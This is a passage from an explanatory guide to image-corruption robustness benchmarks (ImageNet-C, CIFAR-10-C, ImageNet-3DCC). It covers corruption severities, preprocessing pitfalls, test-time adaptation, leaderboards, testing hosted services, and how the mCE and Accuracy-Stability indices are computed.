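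Hendrycks and Dietterich made four extra types for validation, one for each group: speckle noise, which is stronger where the image is brighter; Gaussian blur; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens; and saturation, which makes colours weaker or stronger. Developers can use these to choose between versions of a method, then use the 15 test types only once. If they chose by the score on the test types, they would tend to pick a version that suits those types in particular, and the published score would overstate its robustness.

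This separation is useful but incomplete, because speckle noise resembles the three noises in the test and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. A method tuned on the validation types may therefore still gain more on the test than it would on an unfamiliar corruption. The validation types are also slightly easier, at least for AlexNet, whose average error is 75.2% on them and 78.9% on the 15 test types.

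Some testers may accidentally include the extra types in the final score. ImageNet-C keeps them in a separate archive, but PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.cifar* lists all 19 CIFAR-10-C types together. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C*, also describe both sets as having 19 types. Averaging AlexNet's ImageNet-C errors over 19 types instead of 15 lowers the result from 78.9% to 78.1%.

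### CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny ImageNet-C

A full run on ImageNet-C takes a lot of compute for a researcher who wants to try dozens of ideas, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also offer smaller sets with the same 15 corruption types and five severities. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for a total of 750,000 images, not counting the validation types. CIFAR-100-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Papers with Code's *Tiny-ImageNet-C* lists 750,000 test images and 200,000 validation images for this set.

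In CIFAR-10-C, the smallest set, the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5, and all the image files share one label file (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*). The download is 2.9 gigabytes, which is what 950,000 images of this size take up as raw pixels, so CIFAR-10-C seems to lack the extra layer of JPEG compression that ImageNet-C has.

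The same settings would destroy such small images. A blur disc with a radius of 10 pixels would cover most of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. YAMLE has milder settings for small images, shown here from severity 1 to severity 5.

| Setting | 224 × 224 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Defocus blur, radius in pixels | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
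| Pixelation, remaining share of width | 0.6 to 0.25 | 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.95 to 0.65 |
| JPEG quality | 25 to 7 | 65 to 25 | 80 to 40 |

The same severity number stands for different corruption strengths at different image sizes. At 32 pixels, the strongest noise is weaker than severity 2 noise on full-size images, and the strongest JPEG compression is weaker than severity 1.

Some corruptions also become a different kind of distortion at 32 pixels. The defocus disc for severities 1 to 3 has a radius of half a pixel or less, so it contains only the central pixel. All the blur then comes from the setting meant to soften the disc's edge, which produces a faint smoothing that bears little resemblance to the blur from a badly focused lens.

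Small images have less detail even before they are corrupted. The harshest pixelation in ImageNet-C still leaves a grid of 56 by 56 blocks, about three times as many as a clean CIFAR-10 image has pixels. A model for large photographs can rely on fine textures such as fur and fabric, which noise and blur damage, but most of that detail is already missing from clean CIFAR-10 images.

Results on small images may not carry over well to larger ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of their paper, that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 version omits this sentence. An early guide to their code still warned that gains on CIFAR-10-C "may be much less indicative" of gains on ImageNet-C, but a later guide dropped the warning. It is safest to treat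 a gain on CIFAR-10-C as a good reason to test on ImageNet-C, not as a substitute for that test.

### ImageNet-3DCC

The fog in ImageNet-C is not very realistic. Its cloud pattern doesn't depend on distance, so a dog near the camera can disappear while the hills behind it stay clear. Defocus blur has the same weakness, because it blurs the whole picture equally, whereas a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp.

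Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* with corruptions that account for the scene's geometry. Ordinary photographs don't include distance measurements, so for ImageNet they used MiDaS, a neural network that estimates the depth of every pixel from a single picture.

Fog is the simplest example. Let $R(x)$ be the clean image at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ the estimated depth, $A$ the colour of the light scattered by the fog and $\beta$ the fog's thickness. The foggy image is

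$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With $\beta=0.5$, an object at depth 1 keeps 61% of its light and an object at depth 4 keeps 14%. Higher severities use thicker fog.

To imitate a lens, the program divides the scene into layers by depth and chooses one region to keep in focus. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, then combines the layers. "Near focus" keeps the foreground sharp, and "far focus" the background.

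For motion blur, the program uses each pixel's depth to place it in a three-dimensional point cloud. It moves an imaginary camera through the scene, renders a view at each step and merges the views. Near objects therefore smear more than distant ones, as they do in a photograph from a moving car. The movement also exposes areas that the original photograph didn't show, which another program fills in by guesswork.

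Kar and colleagues describe 20 types of corruption in all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a collection of robustness tests and models, list the 12 types in ImageNet-3DCC, the version for object recognition:

| Kind | Types in ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|
| Focus | near focus, far focus |
| Camera motion | movement across the scene, movement along the line of sight |
| Lighting | flash |
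| Weather | fog with depth |
| Video | two kinds of H.265 compression, transmission errors |
| Sensor and colour | low-light noise, ISO noise, fewer colour levels |

Applying every corruption type at five severities to the full validation set produces 3 million images. The three sensor and colour types don't use depth. For the video types, the program moves a simulated camera to turn one photograph into a short video, compresses or damages the video, and keeps a single frame.

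The eight types missing from ImageNet-3DCC are two other lighting changes, four viewpoint changes, a change in an object's size, and a change in how much of it another object hides. Kar and colleagues make these from a full three-dimensional model of the scene, which ImageNet photographs lack.

Errors in the estimated depth could make the corruptions unrealistic. Kar and colleagues checked this on Replica, a set of detailed indoor scans with known depths. They made 1,280 corrupted images using the true depths, made them again using MiDaS's estimates, and gave both versions to a network that predicts which way each surface faces. The network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. This is reasonably good, but the test used indoor scenes and a task other than classification. MiDaS may do better or worse on the many animals and outdoor scenes in ImageNet.

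They also compared their focus effects with 200 images made in Adobe After Effects, a professional visual effects program. The surface network's errors on the two sets correlated at 0.80, and the flat defocus blur from ImageNet-C matched the After Effects images less closely. This supports using depth, but it is weaker evidence of realism because the After Effects images are also artificial.

Kar and colleagues used ImageNet-3DCC to test several networks trained with methods meant to make them robust, and all of them still lost a lot of accuracy. The general trends were similar to those on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. ANT, which trains a network on noise chosen to be difficult for it, has a mean corruption error of 63% on ImageNet-C, compared with 65.3% for AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image (lower is better). The two performed about equally on ImageNet-3DCC.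 Adding DeepAugment, another way of distorting training images, to AugMix lowers the error on ImageNet-C to 53.6%, but it helped much less on ImageNet-3DCC.

Part of a method's lead on ImageNet-C may therefore come from how well it suits that set's corruptions. But these results don't show that geometry is the reason. ImageNet-3DCC also adds video damage and leaves out snow, frost and elastic transformation, so a change in the ranking could come from those differences.

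Kar and colleagues got more direct evidence about geometry by further training a network that predicts surface directions, first on the ImageNet-C types and then on depth-based corruptions as well. The errors below are average differences from the correct answer, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C types | Error on depth-based types | Error on After Effects images |
|---|---|---|---|
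| Original | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| With ImageNet-C types | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| With depth-based types added | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

Training on the ImageNet-C corruption types reduced the error on those types by 10% but the error on the depth-based types by only 3%. Robustness to the ImageNet-C types therefore carried over only partly to the depth-based ones. Adding depth-based corruptions to the training reduced all three errors further. These percentages may differ for classifiers.

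### Choosing a test set

The model's list of classes settles much of the choice, because it has to match the labels in the test set.

| Set | Source images | Corrupted test images | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | 32 × 32 pixels, 10 or 100 classes | 750,000 each | trying out many ideas quickly |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 750,000 | tests with more classes at moderate cost |
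| ImageNet-C | 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 classes | 3.75 million | the main comparison of ImageNet models |
| ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet validation photographs, 1,000 classes | 3 million | a second check, especially for focus, camera motion and video |

ImageNet-C has about 61 times as many pixels as Tiny ImageNet-C and 245 times as many as CIFAR-10-C. Computing time also depends on the model, but these ratios give a rough idea of how much longer ImageNet-C takes. A tester with limited computing time can use part of a large set, provided that every model gets the same part. The ImageNet-3DCC example in RobustBench uses 5,000 images for each type and severity, which cuts the computation to a tenth.

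To support a general claim about ImageNet models, it is probably best to run ImageNet-C first, because it has the most published results, and then ImageNet-3DCC. ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C offer further corruptions. Someone testing a model for a particular use should look at the results for each corruption type before the average. For example, the video results in ImageNet-3DCC matter for a security camera but hardly at all for a catalogue of studio photographs.

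### The limits of five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the five severities for each corruption type by hand, and the same severity can be much harder for one type than for another. AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 60.7% for JPEG compression, 82.0% for defocus blur and 92.3% for impulse noise. A severity of 3 is therefore a poor guide to an image's difficulty unless the corruption type is known. An average error of 92.3% also leaves little room for a weak model to do worse, so the strongest noise levels may not separate weak models at all.

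The steps between severities are uneven as well. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise rises by 0.04 from severity 1 to 2 and by 0.12 from 4 to 5. For saturation, the program removes most of the colour at severities 1 and 2 but makes the colours stronger from severity 3 onwards, so the severities don't follow a single scale.

Kar and colleagues chose corruption strengths more systematically. On their first set of images, they matched each depth-based corruption to its ImageNet-C counterpart by structural similarity, a measure of how closely a corrupted image resembles the original. For example, they adjusted severity 3 of the depth-based blur to have the same average similarity as severity 3 of the flat blur. For corruptions without a counterpart, they kept the similarity within a comparable range. This makes the two benchmarks easier to compare, but two images with the same similarity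 score can still differ in how hard they are to classify.

An average over the five severities also gives each one the same weight. In most real uses, slight blur is surely more common than blur that nearly destroys the picture, so the average is a poor estimate of how often a model will fail in practice. A tester who knows how common each severity is can reweight the error rates accordingly. Five severities are also too few to locate exactly where a model begins to fail, which is one reason to vary the severity continuously.

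## Running every model under the same conditions

Two testers can use the same image files and still report different scores for the same model, because the score also depends on how they resize the images, which labels the model may choose from and which corruption severities they average over. A careful tester settles these choices before running anything, then runs a reference model to check that its published score can be reproduced. The tester runs the candidate models only after that check, and publishes every error rate.

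### The image files

The safest choice is to download the published files and use them unchanged. The CIFAR-10-C download from Hendrycks and Dietterich comes with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a tester's copy produces the same code, it is almost certainly identical to the original.

Some testers generate the corruptions themselves, usually in memory, so a program degrades each image just before the model receives it and never saves the result. This is convenient, but the random patterns differ from those in ImageNet-C's stored files, other software may blur slightly differently, and the images lack the stored files' JPEG compression. A model tested this way may therefore score higher or lower than it would on the stored files.

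*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats corruptions applied in memory and those loaded from stored JPEG files as separate tests, because JPEG compression can change a model's accuracy significantly. Its list of 38 corruptions includes 18 types in both forms, plus greyscale only in memory and glass blur only from the files. Anyone who has to use in-memory corruptions can likewise keep those results out of tables of ImageNet-C scores.

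### Resizing and cropping

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so testers commonly shrink each one until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crop a 224 by 224 square from the centre. ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224. Applying the same steps to them enlarges each image to 256 by 256, which slightly smooths any noise, and then crops away 23% of the picture. A test on clean photographs won't reveal the mistake, because those photographs need both steps.

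The order of corruption and resizing also matters. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise to a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels and then halves its width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. The average of four independent random numbers has half the standard deviation of each one. Noise of severity 5, with a standard deviation of 0.38, therefore reaches the model at about 0.19, which is close to severity 3. A blur disc with a radius of 10 pixels shrinks to a radius of 5, which is between severities 2 and 3. Larger photographs shrink more, so the strength of a given severity would also vary with the size of the photograph.

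Some newer models take images larger than 224 by 224. For these models, the tester has to enlarge the stored images, which adds no detail but changes the grain of the noise. This is acceptable as part of the model's normal preprocessing, as long as the tester reports it.

### Labels and severities

Testing on only some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes saves time, but the score depends on which labels the model can choose from. The tester can keep all 1,000 labels or limit them to the chosen classes, which makes the test much easier. Suppose a model ranks "toy poodle" first and "Persian cat" second for a blurred photograph of a Persian cat. It is wrong when all the labels are available, but right if the shorter list includes "Persian cat" and leaves out "toy poodle".

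*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 classes and the most damaging corruptions. These choices suit its purpose of comparing ways to remove a concept such as "glass blur" from a model's internal representation, but the resulting accuracies are not ImageNet-C scores and shouldn't appear beside them.

There is a good argument for leaving out severity 5, since a label is hardly correct if nobody can see the object. But some papers test *only* at severity 5, such as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025). This cuts the work to a fifth, but it can also change which model ranks first, as these invented error rates show.

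| Model | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 48% |
| B | 35% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 85% | 53% |

A is better on average and B is better at severity 5, where both models fail on most images.

Scores from severity 5 are also easy to misread. At that severity, Nam and colleagues report 36.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 network with TENT, a method meant to improve robustness. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) reports 46.4% for a ResNet-50 without such a method. A reader who missed the difference in severity might conclude that TENT lowers accuracy.

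### Reproducing a published score

Before testing a new model, the tester runs one whose result is already known, usually ResNet-50. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, a copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's guide to their code, lists ResNet-50 with a clean error of 23.85% and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, scaled so that AlexNet's mCE is 100%.

The tester needs the same trained weights as well as the same architecture. Wang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, but theirs had a clean error of 19.91% and an mCE of 67.98%. The lower clean error suggests a better training recipe. A network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, has an mCE of 69.3%. That is 7.4 points better than the first ResNet-50 but 1.3 points worse than the second, so "an improvement over ResNet-50" is hard to interpret without knowing which weights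 were used.

When the files and weights are identical, chance has almost no effect on the result, so even a half-point gap is worth investigating. The pattern of the mismatch usually points to the cause.

| Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| about 99.9% | about 99.9% | labels in a different order |
| too high | too high | wrong colour scaling, or different weights |
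| correct | too low | corruptions added before shrinking |
| correct | slightly off for every type | a second resize and crop, or corruptions computed in memory |
| correct | far too high for every type | severity 5 alone |
| correct | changes with the size of the processing batch | a model that adapts to the test images |

If the tester can't find the cause, the fallback is to report the reference model's score from the same run next to the new results. In the guide's example, Lopes and colleagues developed Patch Uniform, a way of adding noise to parts of the training images, and reached an mCE of 74.3%, only 2.4 points better than the usual ResNet-50. But their own ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6%, so the gain over that network was 6.3 points. The guide treats the larger figure as the fairer one. That seems right if the same difference in training or testing affected both networks, though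 the guide doesn't explain the difference.

### Publishing every error rate

The full ImageNet-C result for each model is a table of 75 error rates, plus the clean error. The tester should publish it with the source of the files, the preprocessing steps and the exact model version. Anyone can then compute a different average, or leave out a severity, without running the models again. According to the guide, readers should also look at all 15 corruption types, because some methods help on some types and do harm on others.

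Much of the literature does not meet this standard. Wang and colleagues collected published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods that use ResNet-50. About a quarter of the methods have no reported mCE, others have an mCE but no average error, and very few have both. So they built their own test framework and ran several dozen networks through it, using the same AlexNet as the reference for every network.

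Missing detail also makes mistakes hard to spot. The survey gives AFA, a method that adds wave patterns to training images, an average error of 46.2% on corrupted images and an mCE of 68%. These figures are inconsistent with the survey's own tests, where a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 67.98% had an accuracy of 46.4%, or an error of 53.6%. The 46.2% for AFA is probably an accuracy listed by mistake in a column of errors.

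DDA, which alters test images to look more like training images, has a listed error of 70.3%, probably measured at severity 5 alone. If the figure covered all severities, DDA would do much worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7%, which gets about 60% of the corrupted images wrong. Reporting the error at each severity would remove the ambiguity.

### Models that adapt during the test

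Unlike a fixed model, a model that uses test-time adaptation adjusts to the test images as they arrive, without using their labels. Its score therefore depends partly on which images it processes together.

The simplest form uses batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that puts internal signals on a common scale. If $z$ is the strength of one signal, the network computes

$$\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},$$

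where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation. (It then applies a learned scale and shift.) An ordinary network uses values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored during training. An adapting network recomputes them from the processing batch, the group of images that it handles at once.

Suppose a signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear photographs, and fog reduces these to 1 and 0.5. A signal one standard deviation above the mean is 3 on a clear photograph and 1.5 on a foggy one. If the network normalizes the foggy signal with the stored mean and standard deviation from clear photographs, it gets $(1.5-2)/1=-0.5$, so a strong signal looks weak. If it uses the mean and standard deviation from a batch of foggy images, it gets $(1.5-1)/0.5=1$, the same as on a clear photograph.

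Now suppose half the batch is foggy and the other half is noisy, and the noise raises the signal's mean to 3 and leaves its standard deviation at 1. The whole batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.27, so the foggy signal becomes $-0.39$. Nearly all the benefit is gone, although the network and the foggy image haven't changed.

The size of the batch matters too. As Wang and colleagues point out, a single image is not enough to give representative statistics. Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, reduced this problem by blending the stored and new values:

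$$\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the processing batch, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored value gets. They blended the variances in the same way. With $N=16$, a batch of 64 images gets 80% of the weight and a single image gets 6%, so the network adapts strongly when it processes 64 images at a time but barely at all when it processes one.

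Schneider and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2% without further training. That is slightly better than ANT (63%) and clearly better than AugMix (65.3%), which both leave the network fixed after training. Ranking all three together would be misleading, because the adapted network had access to groups of test images with the same corruption. A camera in steady rain might provide such groups, but a website that receives photographs from thousands of strangers would not.

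Later methods also change some of the network's learned weights during the test. TENT, for example, adjusts them to make the network's answers more confident. Nam and colleagues ran five such methods both with a single corruption type throughout and with types that changed over time, in runs of varying length. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5.

| Method | One corruption type | Changing types |
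|---|---|---|
| SAR | 54.2% | 50.6% |
| TENT | 52.7% | 45.7% |
| SoTTA | 51.1% | 48.6% |
| RoTTA | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| EATA | 33.1% | 43.7% |

RoTTA lost 13 points and fell to last place, while EATA gained more than 10. On ImageNet-C, all five did somewhat better with changing corruption types. There is therefore no simple correction for the order of the images, and a tester has to choose an order that resembles the intended use.

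The model also changes in ways that accuracy may not show. When Nam and colleagues used TENT on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy tripled over the run. A single score averaged over the run would not show this increase.

The way image files are stored can affect the results of a model that adapts during testing, but not those of a fixed model. A program that reads a CIFAR-10-C file from start to finish gives the model the mildest images first and the harshest last. ImageNet-C keeps each class in a separate folder, so without shuffling, a batch may contain only one or two classes. For an adapting model, the tester should shuffle the images in a recorded order, state the batch size, say whether the model is reset for each corruption, and list the result separately.

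A tester can easily check whether a model adapts by running the same thousand images twice, once one at a time and once in large batches. A fixed model should give the same answers both times, apart from an occasional change due to rounding.

### RobustBench's leaderboards

A public leaderboard can do part of this work by testing every entry with the same code. RobustBench began with adversarial robustness, and its paper *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* describes three restrictions on the models it accepts. A model's gradients must generally not be zero, its predictions must be deterministic, and it must not run an optimisation while it classifies. These rules are meant to make automated attacks reliable, which is not a concern for corruption tests, but the third would still rule out a method like TENT.

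The CIFAR-10-C leaderboard at RobustBench lists each entry's paper, clean accuracy, accuracy on corrupted images, architecture and place of publication, and whether its developers used extra training data. In August 2025 it had 23 entries, five of them with extra data. Some entries also have short notes. One has a warning that its developers trained it on Gaussian noise, which is also in the test. Another has a note that it used extra data only indirectly, through networks trained partly on that data. The top entry is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks.

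These disclosures are useful, especially the one about Gaussian noise, which the accuracy alone would not reveal. But the board has no columns for preprocessing, processing batch size, or the amount of computation an ensemble requires.

Two entries shared first place at 92.78% on corrupted images, compared with 73.46% for a network with standard training. The newest entries dated from 2022, so the leaderboard is more useful for finding tested reference models than for identifying the current best.

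### Testing a hosted service

When testing a commercial service, the tester sends each image over the internet and has very little control over how the service processes it. Many services also return free text instead of ImageNet labels, so the tester has to write a rule for converting text into labels before seeing any results.

Synonyms are easier to score than answers that are right but too general, such as "dog" for a German shepherd. Some ImageNet labels are also ambiguous. For example, "crane" is the name of both a bird class and a machine class. The tester can include the list of labels in the request and ask for exactly one, but a list of 1,000 is long and its order might influence the answer. Alternatively, the tester can score only broad classes, which makes the test easier for every service.

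Corruption may also change how a service answers. The service might return "German shepherd" for a clear photograph and "an animal in fog" for a foggy one. A strict rule counts the second answer as an error, although it is only less specific. The tester should therefore report, for each severity, the share of answers that match no label. If that share rises sharply, part of the apparent loss of robustness comes from vaguer answers or refusals.

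A hosted classification service may shrink, compress or clean up an image before any network receives it. The test is still fair because customers' images get the same treatment, but the score then describes the whole service rather than the network alone. The tester can check whether image size matters by sending some images both at their original size and enlarged. Running ResNet-50 locally on the same files is still worthwhile, although it checks only the files and the scoring.

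Silent updates are a bigger problem, because the company hosting the model can replace it halfway through the test. At ten images a second, the 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C take more than four days. Using 5,000 photographs for each corruption type and severity cuts the run to about ten and a half hours, which leaves less time for an update. Sending the images in random order also helps, because if the tester finishes all the noise images before starting on the blur, the effect of an update in between will look like a difference between noise and blur.

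To detect an update, the tester can send the same 500 images at the start, middle and end of the run. Some services give varying answers to the same image, so the tester first sends the set twice in a row to measure the normal variation. If a service normally gives constant answers and an update changes 2% of them, about ten of the 500 will differ, and the chance of seeing no change is below one in 10,000. If an update changes only 0.5% of answers, the tester will miss it about 8% of the time. Testers should publish every score with the dates of the run and any version name the company provides, so that others can make later comparisons.

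In June 2023, the engineering association IEEE published Standard 3129-2023 on the robustness of AI-based image recognition services, which remains active (IEEE, 2023). The standard provides test specifications with indicators for both common corruptions and adversarial attacks, describes the threats from attacks, and sets up a framework for assessing a service under various settings. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 3129-2023*, its scope also includes robustness requirements.

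IEEE's public summary doesn't specify a shared image set or a pass mark, so a buyer who hears that a service has passed a test under the standard should ask which corruptions, strengths and images the tester used, and when the test took place. The same working group's later standard for language services, 3168-2024, allows for evaluation before and after deployment. An image service that its owner can change at any time needs repeated tests just as much.

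## Reducing the error rates to one robustness index

A table of 75 error rates is the fullest record of a corruption test, but it doesn't rank models. One model may do better on blur and another on snow, so choosing between them requires a rule for weighing the corruptions against each other. A robustness index applies such a rule to combine all of a model's error rates into one number. The usual index for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced along with the images.

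### The mean corruption error, step by step

The calculation starts from $E^f_{s,c}$, the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. For each type, the tester adds up the model's errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The result is the corruption error (CE):

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

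Here is the calculation for one corruption type, with invented error rates.

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 280 |
| Reference model | 60% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 400 |

The CE is 280/400, or 70%, so the tested model makes 30% fewer errors than the reference. Dividing at each severity first and averaging the five ratios would give a lower figure, 67.8%, because the model's large relative lead on mild corruption would count for more. The formula adds the error rates before dividing, so an error at severity 1 has the same weight as an error at severity 5.

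The mCE is the plain average of the CEs over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

AlexNet therefore has an mCE of 100%, and lower is better. The formula doesn't include the clean error, but a variant, the relative mCE, uses the rise in error above the clean level.

For ResNet-50, which has a clean error of 23.9%, the 2019 results are as follows.

| Group | CE for each type | Group average |
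|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80%, shot 82%, impulse 83% | 81.7% |
| Blur | defocus 75%, frosted glass 89%, motion 78%, zoom 80% | 80.5% |
| Weather | snow 78%, frost 75%, fog 66%, brightness 57% | 69.0% |
| Digital | contrast 71%, elastic 85%, pixelation 77%, JPEG 77% | 77.5% |

The 15 values sum to 1,153 and average 76.9%. The published mCE is 76.7%, and the gap presumably comes from rounding in the printed CEs.

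A CE is a model's error relative to AlexNet's, so it is a poor measure of how often the model fails. Multiplying each of ResNet-50's CEs by AlexNet's average error on the same corruption gives ResNet-50's error rate on that corruption.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |
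| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 62% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 77% |

ResNet-50 has a slightly higher CE for JPEG compression than for defocus blur, even though it misclassifies far fewer of the JPEG images. This is because CE is measured relative to AlexNet's error rate, which is also lower for JPEG compression.

### How the reference model sets the weights

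Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They add that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong. Any baseline does produce a usable score, but the choice can change which classifier scores best.

To see why, let $\bar{E}_c$ be the tested model's average error on type $c$ over the five severities, and $r_c$ the reference model's. Then

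$$\mathrm{mCE}=\sum_c\frac{1}{15\,r_c}\,\bar{E}_c.$$

The mCE is thus a weighted sum of ordinary error rates. The weights come from the reference, and types on which it has a lower error rate get larger weights. With AlexNet as the reference, one extra point of error raises the CE by 1.77 points for brightness and by 1.08 points for impulse noise.

Suppose a benchmark has two corruptions, on which the reference errs 90% and 60% of the time.

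| | Error on corruption 1 | Error on corruption 2 | Mean error | CE 1 | CE 2 | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model X | 60% | 48% | 54% | 66.7% | 80% | 73.3% |
| Model Y | 72% | 39% | 55.5% | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |

X makes fewer errors overall, but Y has the better mCE. X leads by 12 points on the first corruption and trails by 9 on the second. Dividing by 90% turns the 12-point lead into 13.3 points of CE, while dividing by 60% turns the 9-point deficit into 15.

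If the reference erred 75% of the time on the first corruption instead of 90%, X would have an mCE of 80% and Y 80.5%, so X would rank ahead even though neither model had changed. The order is the same for every reference only when one model is at least as good as the other on every corruption type, because that model then ranks ahead whichever reference is used.

There is a reasonable case for the division, because a plain average gives less credit to a model that halves its errors on an easy corruption, from 20% to 10%, than to one that goes from 90% to 75% on a hard one, although the first improvement may be more impressive. But someone who has to deal with the mistakes will care how many there are, and a mistake on a bright image matters as much as one on a noisy image. The weights also reflect the strengths of a network from 2012 rather than how common the corruptions are.

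AlexNet is useful as a reference because it does poorly on every corruption. A strong modern network might misclassify 15% of brightened images and 60% of noisy ones. If that network were the reference, a point of error on brightness would count four times as much as a point on noise. With AlexNet, a point on brightness counts only 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. Replacing AlexNet would also mean that new scores were not directly comparable with published ones, though anyone who has a model's 15 CEs and AlexNet's error rates can convert the CEs to a new reference.

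### Plain average accuracy

An alternative to mCE is the average accuracy over all corruption types and severities, or the average error, which is 100% minus that accuracy. The average error equals an mCE whose reference model gets every image wrong. Both averages are easy to interpret and need no reference results, and RobustBench ranks models on CIFAR-10-C by average accuracy.

The choice between mCE and plain accuracy matters less in practice than the example of X and Y might suggest. Wang and colleagues report both for 24 networks trained on the standard ImageNet training set, and on ImageNet-C both measures rank all 24 in the same order. Most good models do better than weaker ones on nearly every corruption, so the weights have little effect on the ranking.

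When two networks are within about a point of each other on either index, their order may depend on which index is used. ConvNeXt-L, one of the networks tested with extra training data, has an accuracy of 63.17% on corrupted images, against 62.7% for VOLO-D3 from the group of 24. But VOLO-D3 has the slightly better mCE, at 46.92% against 47.05%. On ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten further corruption types, even first place among the 24 depends on the index. MaxViT-L has the lowest mCE (36.68%, against 37.92% for MViTv2-L), while MViTv2-L has the highest accuracy (71.25%, against 70.76%).

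The two scales also have different units. Between the survey's ResNet-50 and MViTv2-L, the mCE falls by 26.1 points and the average error by 20.8. A point of mCE corresponds to about 0.8 points of accuracy here, so the same improvement looks a little larger when a paper reports it in mCE.

A more serious confusion arises when researchers report a plain average under the name "mCE". *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that explains its answers by pointing to regions of the image. The researchers say they follow the standard mCE protocol on CIFAR-10-C, but in their appendix they describe the figures as errors averaged over severities. They also list a separate "mCE" for each corruption type, although the "m" stands for the mean over all types. The figures appear to be ordinary error rates.

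Their classifier averages 35.8% over the 15 corruption types. If that is an ordinary error rate, the classifier labels 64.2% of corrupted images correctly, well below the 73.46% for the network with standard training on RobustBench's leaderboard. If it is a true mCE, the classifier makes 64% fewer errors than the reference model, which sounds excellent. Readers can usually tell which it is by checking whether the paper names a reference model. If it doesn't, the "mCE" is probably an average error.

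### The Accuracy-Stability Index

An average can hide large swings in accuracy between conditions. A model with 80% accuracy under every condition has the same mean as one that alternates between 95% and 65%, but the first is surely preferable for a self-driving car. Dai and Berleant (2023) proposed the Accuracy-Stability Index (ASI) to score models on steadiness as well as accuracy.

They test a model on 69 sets of CIFAR-10 images, one clean and 68 corrupted, and compute the mean accuracy $A$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 69 accuracies, both in per cent. The coefficient of variation, $CV=100\,\sigma/A$, expresses the spread as a percentage of the mean. The index is

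$$\mathrm{ASI}=\frac{A-CV}{A+CV}.$$

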